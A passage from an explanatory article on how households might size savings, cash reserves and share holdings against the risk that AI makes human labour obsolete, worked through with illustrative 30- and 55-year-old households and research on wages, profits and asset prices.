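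### How obsolescence pulls the equity share both ways

An obsolescence hazard works like a higher discount rate. If pay has a 2.9% chance of disappearing each year, pay due in 20 years has only a 56% chance of arriving. To allow for this, the household can add the hazard to its discount rate, which makes 6.9%. In the capital boom and the double loss, pay falls by 80%, so only four-fifths of it needs the higher rate:

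H = 0.2 × (human capital at 4%) + 0.8 × (human capital at 6.9%)

| | Aged 30 | Aged 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Human capital without the hazard | $1,120,000 | $487,000 |
| Human capital with the hazard | $852,000 | $436,000 |
| Standard equity share without the hazard | 578% | 45% |
| Standard equity share with the hazard | 446% | 43% |

The younger household is about $268,000 poorer than it thought, but the advice hardly changes. Even if pay were certain to collapse tomorrow, the remaining fifth of the 30-year-old's future pay would be worth $224,000, and the standard rule would still give an equity share of 135%.

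This calculation lowers the average value of future pay but leaves out the risk of losing it, which Bagliano and colleagues found matters much more. A hazard of 2.9% a year is about 19 times the chance of a personal disaster they used, and even 0.7% is nearly five times as high. If share prices were unrelated to obsolescence, a worker with a gamma of 5 should probably hold less than half of their savings in shares.

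But there probably is a connection, and it could work in either direction. In the capital boom, a dollar of shares gains two dollars just as pay collapses, while in the double loss it loses 20 cents. The household is poorer in the double loss, so each dollar matters more to it there. With a gamma of 5, halving a person's total wealth makes an extra dollar worth 2⁵, or 32, times as much to them.

Suppose the 30-year-old has put all $50,000 into shares. Savings and remaining pay would together be worth $374,000 after a capital boom and $264,000 after a double loss. An extra dollar would be worth (374 / 264)⁵, or about 5.7, times as much after the double loss as after the boom. Each dollar in shares gains two dollars in the boom and loses 20 cents in the double loss, which hurts as much as losing $1.14 in the boom. Shares are therefore a worthwhile hedge as long as the capital boom accounts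 for at least 36% of the risk of collapse.

The 55-year-old has more to lose. With 45% of savings in shares, that household would have $1,234,000 after a boom and $644,000 after a double loss, which makes a dollar 26 times as valuable in the double loss. Holding more shares as a hedge would make sense only if the capital boom accounted for at least 72% of the risk. (These thresholds leave out the 4% a year that shares are expected to earn anyway, which is a separate reason to own them.)

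A young worker who thinks the two kinds of collapse are about equally likely therefore has good reason to hold mostly shares, despite the disaster models. An older worker with the same view has no reason to go above 45%, and some reason to stay below it. The past relationship between shares and wages offers some guidance on these odds, but nobody has seen a collapse of this kind.

Economists have only begun to apply life-cycle models to AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Human Capital Risk and Household Portfolio Choice*, a Cambridge working paper announced in August 2026, covers the subject of this calculation and cites Viceira as well as Benzoni and colleagues.

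*Adapting to AI* (Chu, 2026) describes a model from the asset manager BlackRock that combines American data on earnings, employment and mortality with estimates of how AI will change the tasks in each occupation. Chu expects AI to let fewer people do more in jobs such as programming, administrative and legal work. The model compares a sudden change in income with a gradual change that workers anticipate and a gradual change that they don't. Gradual changes that nobody anticipates can do more harm than sudden ones, because people keep saving and investing for a career they no longer have. Workers who anticipate the change can save more early on and avoid sharp cuts later.

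That finding is useful to someone whose pay might stagnate for ten years. It has little bearing on obsolescence, because Chu's main concern is that AI will make incomes more unequal, even if average pay keeps growing. The recommendations also deserve some caution, because Chu advises "maintaining thoughtful equity exposure" and then promotes BlackRock's own retirement funds and income products.

### How many shares would replace lost pay

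A household can also work backwards from the loss. If pay falls by a fraction L and each dollar of shares gains g dollars, the shareholding that makes up the whole loss is

shares needed = L × H / g

In the capital boom, L is 0.8 and g is 2.

| | Aged 30 | Aged 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Human capital lost | $896,000 | $389,000 |
| Shares needed | $448,000 | $195,000 |
| Shares needed, relative to savings | 9 times | 32% |
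| Loss covered if all savings are in shares | 11% | more than three times over |

The 30-year-old cannot buy this hedge without borrowing, and borrowing that much would bankrupt them in an AI bust. The 55-year-old needs to hold only a third of their savings in shares, which is less than the standard rule recommends. With 45% in shares, the 55-year-old's household would be nearly $150,000 better off after a capital boom than if pay had held up.

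So the older household could cut its equity share to 32% and still be fully hedged against the boom. In a double loss, it would lose $39,000 on its shares, compared with $54,000 at 45%, but it would give up some of the return that shares earn in ordinary times. Any equity share between 32% and 45% is defensible, depending on how the household rates the odds. The calculation is sensitive to how far shares rise. If they only doubled, the 55-year-old would need 65% of savings in shares to replace the lost pay, and the 30-year-old would need 18 times their savings.

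Replacing lost pay also requires selling shares at some point. After a capital boom, the 55-year-old who began with 45% in shares would have 71% of a much larger portfolio in them and very little future pay. The standard rule would then put only 27% in shares, and a household that kept all its shares would be relying on a second boom for its pension. Van Bilsen and colleagues likewise find that a lasting drop in pay should lead people to hold fewer shares. In their model, people judge their spending against what they are used to, and a pay cut makes them more cautious because they worry about keeping up that standard in retirement.

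If the collapse doesn't come soon, the younger household will need less in shares to be fully hedged. At the same pay, it would need $375,000 at age 40, $267,000 at 50 and $107,000 at 60, because it would have fewer years of pay left to replace. Whether it ever owns that much depends far more on how much it saves than on how it divides its first $50,000.

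## Deciding how much to save and how much to keep in cash

In January 2026 Elon Musk told people not to worry about saving for a retirement 10 or 20 years away, because "it won't matter". He expects AI and robots to produce so much that everyone can have whatever they want, with or without savings (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*).

Allison Schrager disagrees with Musk in a Bloomberg article that Advisor Perspectives republished. If AI turns out like railways or electricity, she argues, share prices will rise, but not by enough to make up for how little Americans save. If AI is more powerful than that, people may live longer and need money for more years, and they will still want other people to care for them. If AI disappoints, markets may stay down for years. Musk would be right if AI killed everyone, but she does not think anyone should plan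 for retirement on that assumption.

### What would make saving pointless

Low prices alone don't support Musk's advice. If AI made everything 90% cheaper, $50,000 of savings would buy what $500,000 buys today, and people would be glad they had saved. They could safely stop saving only if they no longer needed money, or if somebody gave them enough. Musk assumes that everyone will receive a very high income, but that would take political decisions as well as cheap robots. Some things, such as land and perhaps human care, would also stay scarce, and people with savings could outbid those without.

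The payments would also have to start in time. Suppose the 30-year-old household has been saving 10% of its pay, then stops and has an extra $6,000 a year to spend. If Musk turns out to be wrong and the household starts saving again at 40, it will be $72,000 behind at a 4% return, and the gap will grow to $192,000 by age 65. If it keeps saving and Musk is right, it will only have spent a little less in the years before everything became plentiful.

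Schrager expects pay to rise for work that AI cannot do, but her argument also leaves out futures in which most pay collapses. Such a collapse would strengthen her case if savings kept their value, but weaken it if governments gave money only to people without savings. Some benefits for disabled Americans already have asset limits that discourage saving, according to the Federal Reserve's *Savings and Investments*.

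### Why abundance and fear pull in opposite directions

Economists describe the choice between spending and saving with the Euler equation. A household is saving the right amount when its last dollar of savings will do it as much good next year as spending that dollar would do today. Interest makes the saved dollar bigger. On the other hand, people are impatient, and a household that expects to be richer next year will value an extra dollar less by then. These effects balance when

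interest rate = impatience + γ × growth in spending

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives an example with impatience of 1% a year and a gamma of 1. If spending grows by 1% a year, the interest rate that balances the equation is 2%. If AI raises growth to 30%, the rate is 31%, and with a gamma of 5 it would be 151%. At any lower rate, people would rather spend more now and less later, when they will be richer. A risk of human extinction also raises the rate, because people are less likely to live to use their savings.

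This is the respectable version of Musk's argument, and it holds only if the household shares in the growth. When growth is uncertain, Chow and colleagues subtract a term for risk:

interest rate = impatience + γ × average growth − ½ × γ² × variance of growth

Because gamma is squared in the last term, a cautious household may want to save more even if it expects to become much richer on average. Suppose AI will either double the household's spending or, if the household is left out of the gains, halve it. With a gamma of 5, an extra dollar would be worth 1/32 as much as today in the first case and 32 times as much in the second. Ignoring interest and impatience, the household should save more if it thinks the chance of being left out is above 3%. With a gamma of 1, the threshold is 33%.

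Abundance might reduce the value of money less than this calculation implies. Chow and colleagues note that an extra dollar could stay valuable if AI keeps inventing new things to buy, such as Schrager's cure for cancer. It could also stay valuable if people mostly care about how their spending compares with everyone else's.

### A race to own the machines

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models people who save because they fear being left out. One day, at an uncertain date, AI replaces all human workers. The total amount of labour stays the same, but AI now does it, and each household receives a share of the AI workers and their pay. The share depends on how much capital the household owns that day:

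household's share of AI labour ∝ (its capital / average capital)^λ

If lambda (λ) is 0, every household gets the same amount of AI labour. If it is 1, a household that is 10% richer than average gets 10% more than average, and higher values favour the rich even more.

Suppose AI labour will earn $60,000 a year per household. A household that becomes 10% richer than the others will receive $66,000, so each has a reason to save more. But if they all become 10% richer, each still receives $60,000. Maresca calls this a form of prisoner's dilemma, because all households would be better off if they agreed to save less, but any household that did so alone would fall behind.

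The race also raises interest rates. Only capital counts towards someone's share of AI labour, so people who lend money instead of buying capital want a higher interest rate to make up for the share they forgo. Maresca calculates one-year rates using forecasts of AI's arrival from the researcher Ajeya Cotra and from the forecasting site Metaculus, which gives a higher probability of arrival in the next few years.

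| How AI labour is shared out | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| Equally (λ = 0) | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| In proportion to wealth (λ = 1) | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Favouring the rich (λ = 2) | 10.5% | 17.7% |
| Strongly favouring the rich (λ = 4) | 10.9% | 18.5% |

Households in the model begin by saving about 80% of the economy's output, which Maresca admits is extreme. For a household with $60,000 of take-home pay, that would be like living on $12,000. Without the race, the model's households would instead run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years, because they expect to be rich.

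The race is futile because the paper assumes that total labour is fixed. In reality companies could add AI workers, as in the square-root example, and somebody would have to pay for them. A commenter on *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI*, a forum post about the paper, objected that savings would fund data centres and bring the benefits of AI forward, so saving more would not be self-defeating. Maresca called the criticism reasonable and replied that both mechanisms are probably at work. If the supply of AI workers can grow, people would have more reason to compete for things in fixed supply, such as land.

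Maresca also assumes that productivity grows by 30% a year once AI takes over. This alone does little to raise the one-year rate, which is only about 3% in the equal-sharing case with the same growth, but it does raise 30-year rates to between 5.7% and 7.2%. Combined with a higher gamma, such fast growth would largely remove the reason to race. Maresca uses a gamma of 1, so a share of AI pay is about as valuable in the tenth year of the boom as in the first. With a gamma of 5, each year's AI pay would be worth 65% less to the household than the previous year's, because the household would already be so rich.

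That is true only of a household with an average share. All households in the model are identical, but our two differ. The 55-year-old has 12 times the 30-year-old's savings and would receive 12 times as much AI labour if lambda were 1, or 144 times as much if it were 2. For the younger household, avoiding a share far below average is a better reason to save than getting one slightly above it.

Later work suggests that interest rates might rise only slightly or even fall. A second paper by Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), finds that the safe rate could fall to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. According to Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*, workers in this model who cannot buy risky assets save desperately, which pushes the rate down. Maresca says the two papers "bracket" the possibilities. Caballero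 (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, also expects downward pressure on rates, because AI shifts income towards owners of capital, who save more of it. Wachter and Wachter find a rise of only about half a percentage point, with long-term growth of around 7%.

The 10–16% is therefore a poor forecast, but in both of Maresca's papers people who fear losing their pay save more, which is the result that matters most to a household. However, the Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026) found that workers who worried about losing their jobs to AI expected to save less. The Boston Fed reports that this pattern was stronger among men and workers over 45, and that difficulty affording everyday costs reinforced it. The survey measured expectations rather than actual savings, but it gives no sign that workers are rushing to save.

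### What extra saving would achieve

Suppose the 30-year-old saves for ten years, all of it in shares that return 4% a year, and then pay collapses. The household then lives on its remaining $12,000 of pay and withdraws 4% of its savings each year.

| Share of pay saved | Yearly spending before | Savings at 40 | Yearly spending after a capital boom | Yearly spending after a double loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
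| 10% | $54,000 | $146,000 | $29,500 | $16,700 |
| 20% | $48,000 | $218,000 | $38,200 | $19,000 |
| 30% | $42,000 | $290,000 | $46,800 | $21,300 |

Raising the saving rate from 10% to 20% cuts the household's current spending by 11%. It would then have 30% more to spend after a capital boom and 14% more after a double loss. Even a 30% saving rate would leave it poor after a double loss. If pay never collapses, the household could use the extra savings to retire earlier.

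How much to save depends heavily on gamma. For a household that saves 20%, a double loss would cut spending from $48,000 to $19,000. With a gamma of 5, an extra dollar would then be about 100 times as valuable, so even a 1.2% chance of a double loss would justify saving more. With a gamma of 2, it would be only about six times as valuable, and the chance would have to be about 20%. At a hazard of 2.9% a year, pay has a 25% chance of collapsing within ten years. If half of that is the double loss, its chance is about 12.5%, which is between the two thresholds. A savings rate of about 20% is therefore reasonable for the younger household if it can afford it, and a very cautious one could justify 30%.

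The older household would gain less from saving more. Doubling its savings rate from 10% to 20% for the next ten years would leave it with only about 7% more at 65, since most of its wealth at that age will come from the $600,000 it already has. It has more reason to worry about losing its job early and having to live on that money.

### Older workers are already leaving exposed jobs

Sanzenbacher (2026), in *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?*, looked for this in the US government's monthly employment survey, which interviews the same people a year apart. For employees aged 55 and over, he scored each occupation from 0 to 100 on how well AI can do its tasks. People in exposed jobs, such as programmers, already tended to stay in work longer than people in physical jobs, so he compared the patterns before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

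Before ChatGPT was released, workers whose jobs scored 18 points higher were about 0.55 percentage points less likely to have stopped working a year later. After the release, that advantage shrank by 0.50 percentage points.

| Occupation, workers 55 and over | Chance of stopping work within a year, before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Painters | 13.5% | 13.7% |
| Accountants and auditors | 9.9% | 12.1% |
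| Computer programmers | 8.7% | 11.1% |

These estimates come from Sanzenbacher's statistical model, which isolates the change linked to AI exposure. The clearest increase was in unemployment, and he found no significant rise in retirement, which suggests many of these people wanted to keep working. Sanzenbacher warns that government research cuts may have reduced employment in exposed jobs separately from AI, and that hiring by AI start-ups may be masking some of the harm.

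For an older programmer, the extra risk is 2.4 percentage points a year, close to the 2.9% hazard of labour obsolescence. Losing one job is far less serious than losing the whole market for human work, but it is already happening, and share prices may not rise to offset the loss. The Pension Research Council's *Artificial Intelligence and Older Workers* finds that older workers are on average better placed than younger ones to benefit from AI, but less able to adjust when it disrupts their work.

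### How many months of cash

Losing a job years before shares surge or the government starts sending money could ruin a household whose long-term plan was sound. If the household has to sell its shares to pay the mortgage, it won't own them when they surge.

Suppose each household needs $3,500 a month for essentials, including a $1,500 mortgage payment, and would receive unemployment benefits of $1,500 a month for six months. The younger household plans for nine months without work, and the older one plans for two years because its earners may struggle more to find another job. These figures are illustrative.

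| | Aged 30 | Aged 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Time without work | 9 months | 24 months |
| Cost of essentials | $31,500 | $84,000 |
| Unemployment benefits | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Cash needed | $22,500 | $75,000 |
| In months of essentials | about 6 | about 21 |
| As a share of savings | 45% | 13% |

Keeping this money in shares would be risky because layoffs and crashes tend to come together. In an AI bust, shares fall by 40%, so the younger household would need $37,500 in shares beforehand to end up with $22,500. It would also miss any later recovery on the shares it sold.

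Pension accounts are even less suitable. Americans who withdraw money before age 59½ usually pay a 10% tax on top of income tax. If income tax takes another 12%, the household keeps 78 cents of each dollar, and it would need about $48,000 of shares in the account before the crash, nearly all its savings. The older household may avoid the 10% tax, because people who leave an employer in or after the year they turn 55 can generally draw on that employer's plan without paying it. They lose this exception if they first move the money to an individual retirement account. In Britain, most people cannot withdraw money from a private pension until they are 55, and the minimum age will rise to 57 in 2028.

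Paying extra off the mortgage saves interest, but it isn't a substitute for cash. The next monthly payment usually stays the same, and a bank is unlikely to lend the money back to someone who has just lost their job.

Cash does not gain from a capital boom. If the younger household keeps $22,500 in cash and $27,500 in shares, a boom will replace 6% of its lost pay, compared with 11% if it held only shares. But it would get the extra 5 percentage points only if the boom came before a layoff forced it to sell. Being able to pay the mortgage matters more than that possible gain, so the younger household should build its reserve first and then put most of its new savings into shares.

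The older household has 45% of its savings in shares and $330,000 elsewhere, so it can take the $75,000 from the latter without selling any of its hedge. Two years' worth of cash may not be enough, however. If the household never worked again, essentials until 65 would cost $420,000, or 70% of its savings. It doesn't need all of that in cash now, but it should not count on shares to cover the first few years.

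Both households should review these amounts as they learn more. In the model in *Optimal Savings under Transition Uncertainty and Learning Dynamics* (2026), people who fear that conditions may not last save more at first. They become less cautious as they learn how long conditions last, but the extra savings still protect them.

Most Americans have far smaller reserves than these. According to American Banker's *Fed survey*, the Federal Reserve surveyed nearly 13,000 adults in October 2025 and found that 55% had set aside enough for three months of expenses, down from 59% in 2021. Another 15% could cover three months by borrowing, selling things or using other savings, and 30% could not cover them at all. Among people aged 30 to 44, 49% had a three-month reserve, compared with 55% of those aged 45 to 59. Only 21% of people with family incomes below $25,000 had one.

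Three months is half of what the younger household needs and a seventh of what the older one needs. People without enough cash often turn to their pensions. Of people laid off in the previous year, 9% had taken money out of a retirement account and 15% had cut their contributions, about twice the rates among other people who had not yet retired.

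## Checking whether shares gain when wages fall

Both households are counting on shares to rise if pay collapses. Shares are a worthwhile hedge for the 30-year-old if at least 36% of the risk of a pay collapse comes from the capital boom, and for the 55-year-old if at least 72% does. The evidence on these odds is indirect. Over several decades, American shareholders have gained at workers' expense. But shares show little sign of rising in the years when workers get bad news about pay, and pay tends to fall when the employer's profits do.

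### What shareholders gained from workers

A small shift of income from wages to profits can move share prices a lot, because profits are much smaller than wages. Suppose workers receive $60 of every $100 an economy produces, and shareholders receive $10. If $5 moves from workers to shareholders, wages fall by 8% and profits rise by 50%.

Between 1989 and 2017, the value of American corporate equity per person grew by 7.2% a year after inflation, to about seven times its starting value. *How the Wealth Was Won* (Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson, 2025) attributes 40% of that growth to income that shifted to shareholders, mostly from workers, and only 25% to economic growth. It attributes another 21% to investors demanding less reward for risk, and 14% to lower interest rates.

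This is the best historical support for using shares as a hedge. Forty per cent of 7.2% is about 2.9 percentage points a year, enough on its own to double the value of equity in about 25 years. An earlier generation would have gained less from shares, since the value of equity grew only a third as much between 1952 and 1988. The shift was also slow and happened while most people kept their jobs, whereas in the capital boom shares have to triple at about the time pay collapses.

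Most workers did not own enough shares to benefit. *Capital Share Risk in U.S. Asset Pricing* ranks households by how much they have in the stock market and shows that a rise in capital's share of income goes with a larger income share for the top 5–10% and a smaller one for the bottom 90%. A hedge that works for shareholders as a group can therefore still fail most households, because they hold so little of it.

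### Pay and shares from year to year

Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh (2008) conclude in *The Returns on Human Capital* that human capital tends to lose value when shares gain, which is what a hedger wants.

Nobody can observe the value of human capital, so Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh inferred it from how much people spend. Their method is easiest to follow in their 2006 draft, which uses American data from 1947 to 2004. Unexpected share returns had a standard deviation of 15.6% a year, compared with only 0.8% for unexpected changes in spending. The correlation between them was 0.24, where 1 would mean that they always moved together and −1 that they always moved in opposite directions. If people's wealth consisted mainly of shares, their spending should have swung much more. They propose that human capital falls in value when shares rise, which keeps total wealth fairly steady. To match the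 spending data, the model needs a correlation of −0.68 between the returns on human capital and on shares, or −0.85 if it counts companies' debt as well as their shares.

This result is weaker evidence for a hedge than it seems. Human capital can lose value because people expect to earn less, or because they discount the same future pay at a higher rate. Only the first leaves a household short of money. Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh estimated changes in expected pay from data on pay, and found that good years for shares tended to bring good news about future pay, which is the opposite of what a hedge needs. The correlation was 0.23, too small to distinguish from zero, but it rose to 0.53 when they included companies' debt. The overall result is negative only because of the discount rate on human capital, which they could not observe and chose to make the model fit.

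Some of their evidence does suggest that shares can hedge against falling wages. Good news about future dividends tended to coincide with bad news about future pay, though the correlation was only −0.21 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also cite research showing that wages and profits often move in opposite directions in other developed countries, and that American shares on average fall on good news about unemployment. Those falls may have more to do with interest rates than with wages, since investors expect higher rates when the economy is strong.

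The model also treats the whole country as one household that does all the work and owns all the shares. Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh tested and rejected other explanations for steady spending, including housing wealth and differences in how willing people are to postpone spending. But if a small minority owns most shares, most people's spending would barely react to the stock market, and spending could stay steady without a fall in human capital.

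Benzoni and colleagues assume the opposite, that pay eventually follows dividends, and their model implies that young workers should own no shares. Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh object that this assumption would make people's spending behave unrealistically, and that statistical tests for such long-run links are not very powerful. Neither side has enough data to settle the question, so a household should not assume that shares will make up for an ordinary bad year at work.

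### When another company wins

Records of individual workers give clearer results. In *Winners and Losers*, Green, Kogan and colleagues (2025) followed the earnings of 780,000 Americans between 1980 and 2020 and matched these records with patents held by the workers' employers and those employers' competitors. They valued each patent by how the owner's share price reacted when the patent was granted. They then estimated what happened over the next five years if innovation was one standard deviation higher, a fairly large difference.

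| Who innovated | Employer's profits | Average earnings growth of existing workers | Earnings growth of the top 5% of earners |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker's employer | up 5.6% | up 0.8 points | up 2.6 points |
| Its competitors | down 4.1% | down 1.2 points | down 4 points |

Workers lose more when a competitor innovates than they gain when their employer does. An employer that expands shares some of the gains with new staff, while one that shrinks cuts the pay and jobs of existing staff. A few workers bear much of the loss. Among the top earners, innovation by competitors lowers median earnings growth by about 2 points but lowers the fifth percentile by 7.1 points.

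Owning the employer's shares therefore adds to an employee's risk, because the shares and the pay are likely to fall together. Shares in the innovating competitors would be a better hedge, and a broad fund holds shares in both the employer and its competitors. In *Technological Innovation and Labor Income Risk*, an earlier version of this research, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020) estimated that workers have a significant need to hedge against such shocks.

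Technology can hurt experienced workers even when it increases demand for labour. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) found that technologies that make workers more productive raise the total wages of the affected groups, mostly because employers hire more people. The newcomers earn more, but the people already in those jobs earn less, especially if they are older, well paid and in white-collar work. So the 55-year-old could lose income to AI long before labour as a whole does, without a stock-market boom to make up for it.

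These comparisons between companies cannot show what the whole stock market would do if nearly all workers lost out at once. They also depend on share prices, so they measure only the innovations of listed companies. The gains might instead go to private companies, or to ones that nobody has founded yet.

That possibility is central to a model published in 2012 by the economists Nicolae Gârleanu, Leonid Kogan and Stavros Panageas. In their model, future innovators start companies that take business from existing ones and make older workers' skills less valuable. The founders keep much of the gain, and investors cannot buy shares in these companies before they are created. People who own every listed share would therefore bear the losses of existing companies without getting all the gains from new ones. Economists use the term "displacement risk" for the risk that the owners of a new technology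 take income from existing workers and shareholders.

Suppose listed companies earn $100 in profits. AI raises total profits to $150, but new companies earn $70 of that, so the existing companies' profits fall to $80. If share prices fall in proportion, today's shareholders lose 20%, as in the double loss, even though total profits have risen by half.

The total value of the stock market can be misleading here. Listing the new companies might raise it by 50%, but a fund that tracks the market has to buy their shares at the going price, using money from selling other holdings or from new investors. The founders and early backers keep the gains made before the listing.

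On 23 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Code software could automate much of the work of modernising programs written in COBOL, an old programming language. IBM's shares fell by more than 13%, according to InvestmentNews' *Why are investors (and many others) so scared of AI right now?* (2026). An IBM programmer who owned the company's shares would have lost savings on the same news that threatened their job. Hardly any ordinary investor could have bought Anthropic shares to offset the loss, because the company was then private.

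### The price of a popular hedge

Chen applies the 2012 model to AI and calculates what investors would pay for shares that protect them. In the model, each year has a small chance of a singularity, the paper's name for a leap in AI that raises total consumption by half but leaves the typical household 25% poorer.

The household can buy shares in AI companies and in other companies, but not founders' private stakes. AI companies initially pay 15% of all dividends. In a singularity, they take a fifth of the other companies' 85%, which raises their share to 32%. Total dividends also grow by half, so AI companies' dividends rise to 3.2 times their old level, while other companies' dividends rise by only 20%.

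The question is how much the household would pay for each share, compared with this year's dividend. Let A be the value today of next year's dividend, for each dollar the company pays now. In the model the dividend after that is worth A², the next A³, and so on, and the sum is

price / dividend = A / (1 − A)

Chen assumes a gamma of 4, normal growth of 2% a year and a discount factor of 0.96, which means that people value next year's wellbeing 4% less than this year's. If the chance of a singularity is 1% a year and there is no risk of extinction, then

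A = 0.96 × 1.02^−3 × (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.75^−4 × G)

where G is how many times larger dividends become in a singularity. The term 0.75^−4 is about 3.16. It means that an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to a household whose spending has just fallen by a quarter. For ordinary companies, G is 1.2, so A is 0.9299 and the price is 0.9299 / 0.0701, or 13.3 times dividends.

The same formula gives about 76 for AI shares, where G is 3.2, but that figure is wrong. The formula assumes that AI shares have the same price-dividend ratio before and after a singularity, which would make sense only if each later singularity could raise their dividends as much as the first. Their share of all dividends would then go from 15% to 32%, 68% and 146%, which is impossible. Chen avoids this problem in the paper's table by working backwards from a distant future in which AI companies already pay nearly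 all dividends, and gets 26.5. The table is therefore the right source for AI share prices.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares, price / dividend | Other shares, price / dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

At a 1% chance, investors pay twice as much for a dollar of AI dividends as for a dollar of other dividends. A risk of extinction narrows the gap because investors would not be alive to use the hedge.

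Buyers accept lower returns in exchange for this protection. At these prices, average annual returns, including dividends, would be about 7.3% for AI shares and 9.9% for other shares.

| | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| Return in a year without a singularity | 5.8% | 9.7% |
| Return in the year of a singularity | 152% | 32% |
| Average return, at a 1% chance | 7.3% | 9.9% |
| Value of $10,000 after 20 years without a singularity | $31,000 | $64,000 |

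That is a lot to give up for insurance that usually wouldn't pay out. If many people want the same hedge, their demand has already raised its price, so a buyer should expect to earn less on average. It may still be worth buying, because the 152% arrives when the household is poorer and needs the money most.

At these prices, AI shares would earn more than other shares on average only if the true chance of a singularity were above about 3% a year. A household that plans for a 2.9% annual chance when market prices reflect a 1% chance would therefore get the hedge almost free. But it would be betting that it understands AI better than other investors do. If everyone in the model put the chance at 2.9%, the price of AI shares would be infinite. This suggests that the model breaks down at such high risks, so its prices should not be read as forecasts.

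A broad fund already contains part of the hedge. At a 1% chance of a singularity, AI shares make up about 26% of the model's stock market by value, and the whole market gains 50% if a singularity happens. This result assumes that dividends from listed companies rise whenever the household is displaced, which rules out losing on both wages and shares. So although the model can help estimate what a hedge might cost, it cannot show that shares will work as one.

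Chen compares these results with the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, which has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. The comparison is only suggestive, because the Nasdaq includes much besides AI and part of its rise reflects higher earnings. Investors who were simply optimistic about AI would also have pushed it up. Chen acknowledges that one proposition in the AI-written paper, about when households would block AI, is incorrect as written. The prices of 13.3 and 26.5 still follow from the stated assumptions.

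A hedge could also be cheap, depending on who sets share prices. Chen assumes the typical household does. *Capital Share Risk in U.S. Asset Pricing* discusses models in which a few wealthy shareholders set them, while most people live on their wages. These shareholders already do well when income moves from wages to profits, so they don't need an asset that pays out then. They would want a higher return for holding it, because it would do badly when workers gained at their expense. A worker could then buy the hedge and also get a higher average return. Both effects may exist, and nobody has measured which is stronger for AI shares.

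### When lost wages reduce profits

Most customers are workers, so falling wages could reduce demand for what companies sell. Brady (2026) describes the worry that AI could be "fantastic for profits and disastrous for demand". This worry comes from *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a February 2026 essay by James Van Geelen, founder of the analysis firm Citrini Research, and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur.

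The essay takes the form of a memo from June 2028. Companies have replaced white-collar workers with AI, and the dismissed workers spend less, so other companies lose sales and cut costs by using more AI. The damage spreads from software companies to lenders and eventually to mortgages, because banks lent to professionals on the assumption that their pay was secure. By the date of the memo, the S&P 500 has fallen 38% and unemployment has reached 10.2% (Lichtenberg, 2026). According to InvestmentNews, the authors presented this as a fictional scenario rather than a forecast, but it contributed to a fall in the stock market on the Monday after it spread.

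Lost wages do not automatically reduce total profits. If a company stops paying a worker $1,000, other companies lose up to $1,000 in sales, but the first company also saves $1,000. The Polish economist Michał Kalecki worked out in the 1930s what total profits depend on instead. In an economy with no government or foreign trade, where workers spend everything they earn,

profits = owners' spending + investment

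Each row in the table below is an amount of money per year. Profits include the money that companies reinvest.

| | Before | Pay falls 80% | Pay falls 80%, investment drops | Pay falls 80%, investment doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages, all spent | 60 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Owners' spending | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Investment | 25 | 25 | 15 | 50 |
| Total sales | 100 | 52 | 42 | 77 |
| Profits | 40 | 40 | 30 | 65 |

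When pay falls and nothing else changes, sales almost halve but profits stay the same. Profits fall if companies respond to lower sales by cancelling new factories and offices. They rise if companies build enough data centres and power stations to make up for those cancellations, or if owners spend their gains. Prices would probably fall as well, so the same profits would buy more. Citrini's crisis is therefore possible, but it requires investment or owners' spending to drop too, while a capital boom requires them to grow quickly. Companies that sell to ordinary households could lose badly in either case, even if total profits were rising.

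Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days, which Lichtenberg's article describes as an argument from macroeconomic fundamentals. InvestmentNews reports that many economists think productivity gains have created more jobs and prosperity in the long run, even after periods of disruption. This view is a good reply to the idea that AI must cause a depression. It is less reassuring about labour obsolescence, because people who lost their jobs to earlier machines could move to work that machines could not do.

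Governments could also break the spiral by sending people money or cutting interest rates. In Kalecki's full equation, government borrowing adds to profits, so a government that borrowed to support unemployed people would support share prices too. If it taxed companies to pay for this, shareholders would keep less. The effect of a collapse in pay on shares therefore depends partly on political decisions.

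Citrini's scenario is also much milder than labour obsolescence. At 10.2% unemployment, about nine in ten people in the labour force still have work. That level of unemployment combined with a 38% fall in shares resembles the AI bust more than the double loss. The fall would cost the 55-year-old about $103,000 of the $270,000 in shares, at a time when finding a new job would be hard. The household would need its cash reserve then, but a crash of this kind is a poor guide to what shares would be worth once AI was doing nearly all work.

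The evidence doesn't justify much confidence in either outcome. Greenwald and colleagues show that shareholders can gain from labour's losses, and Korinek and Suh's model implies a much higher return on capital if pay collapses. But existing shareholders could miss out on these gains because of new companies, heavy taxes or lost customers. For planning, it seems reasonable to assume that the capital boom and the double loss are equally likely. Those odds justify extra shares as a hedge for the 30-year-old, but not for the 55-year-old.

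### Whether people hedge their pay

Sweden has unusually detailed records of what people earn and which shares they own, so researchers can check whether investors try to offset the risk in their pay. The Cambridge working paper *Artificial Intelligence, Human Capital Risk and Household Portfolio Choice* cites two such studies, which reach rather different conclusions.

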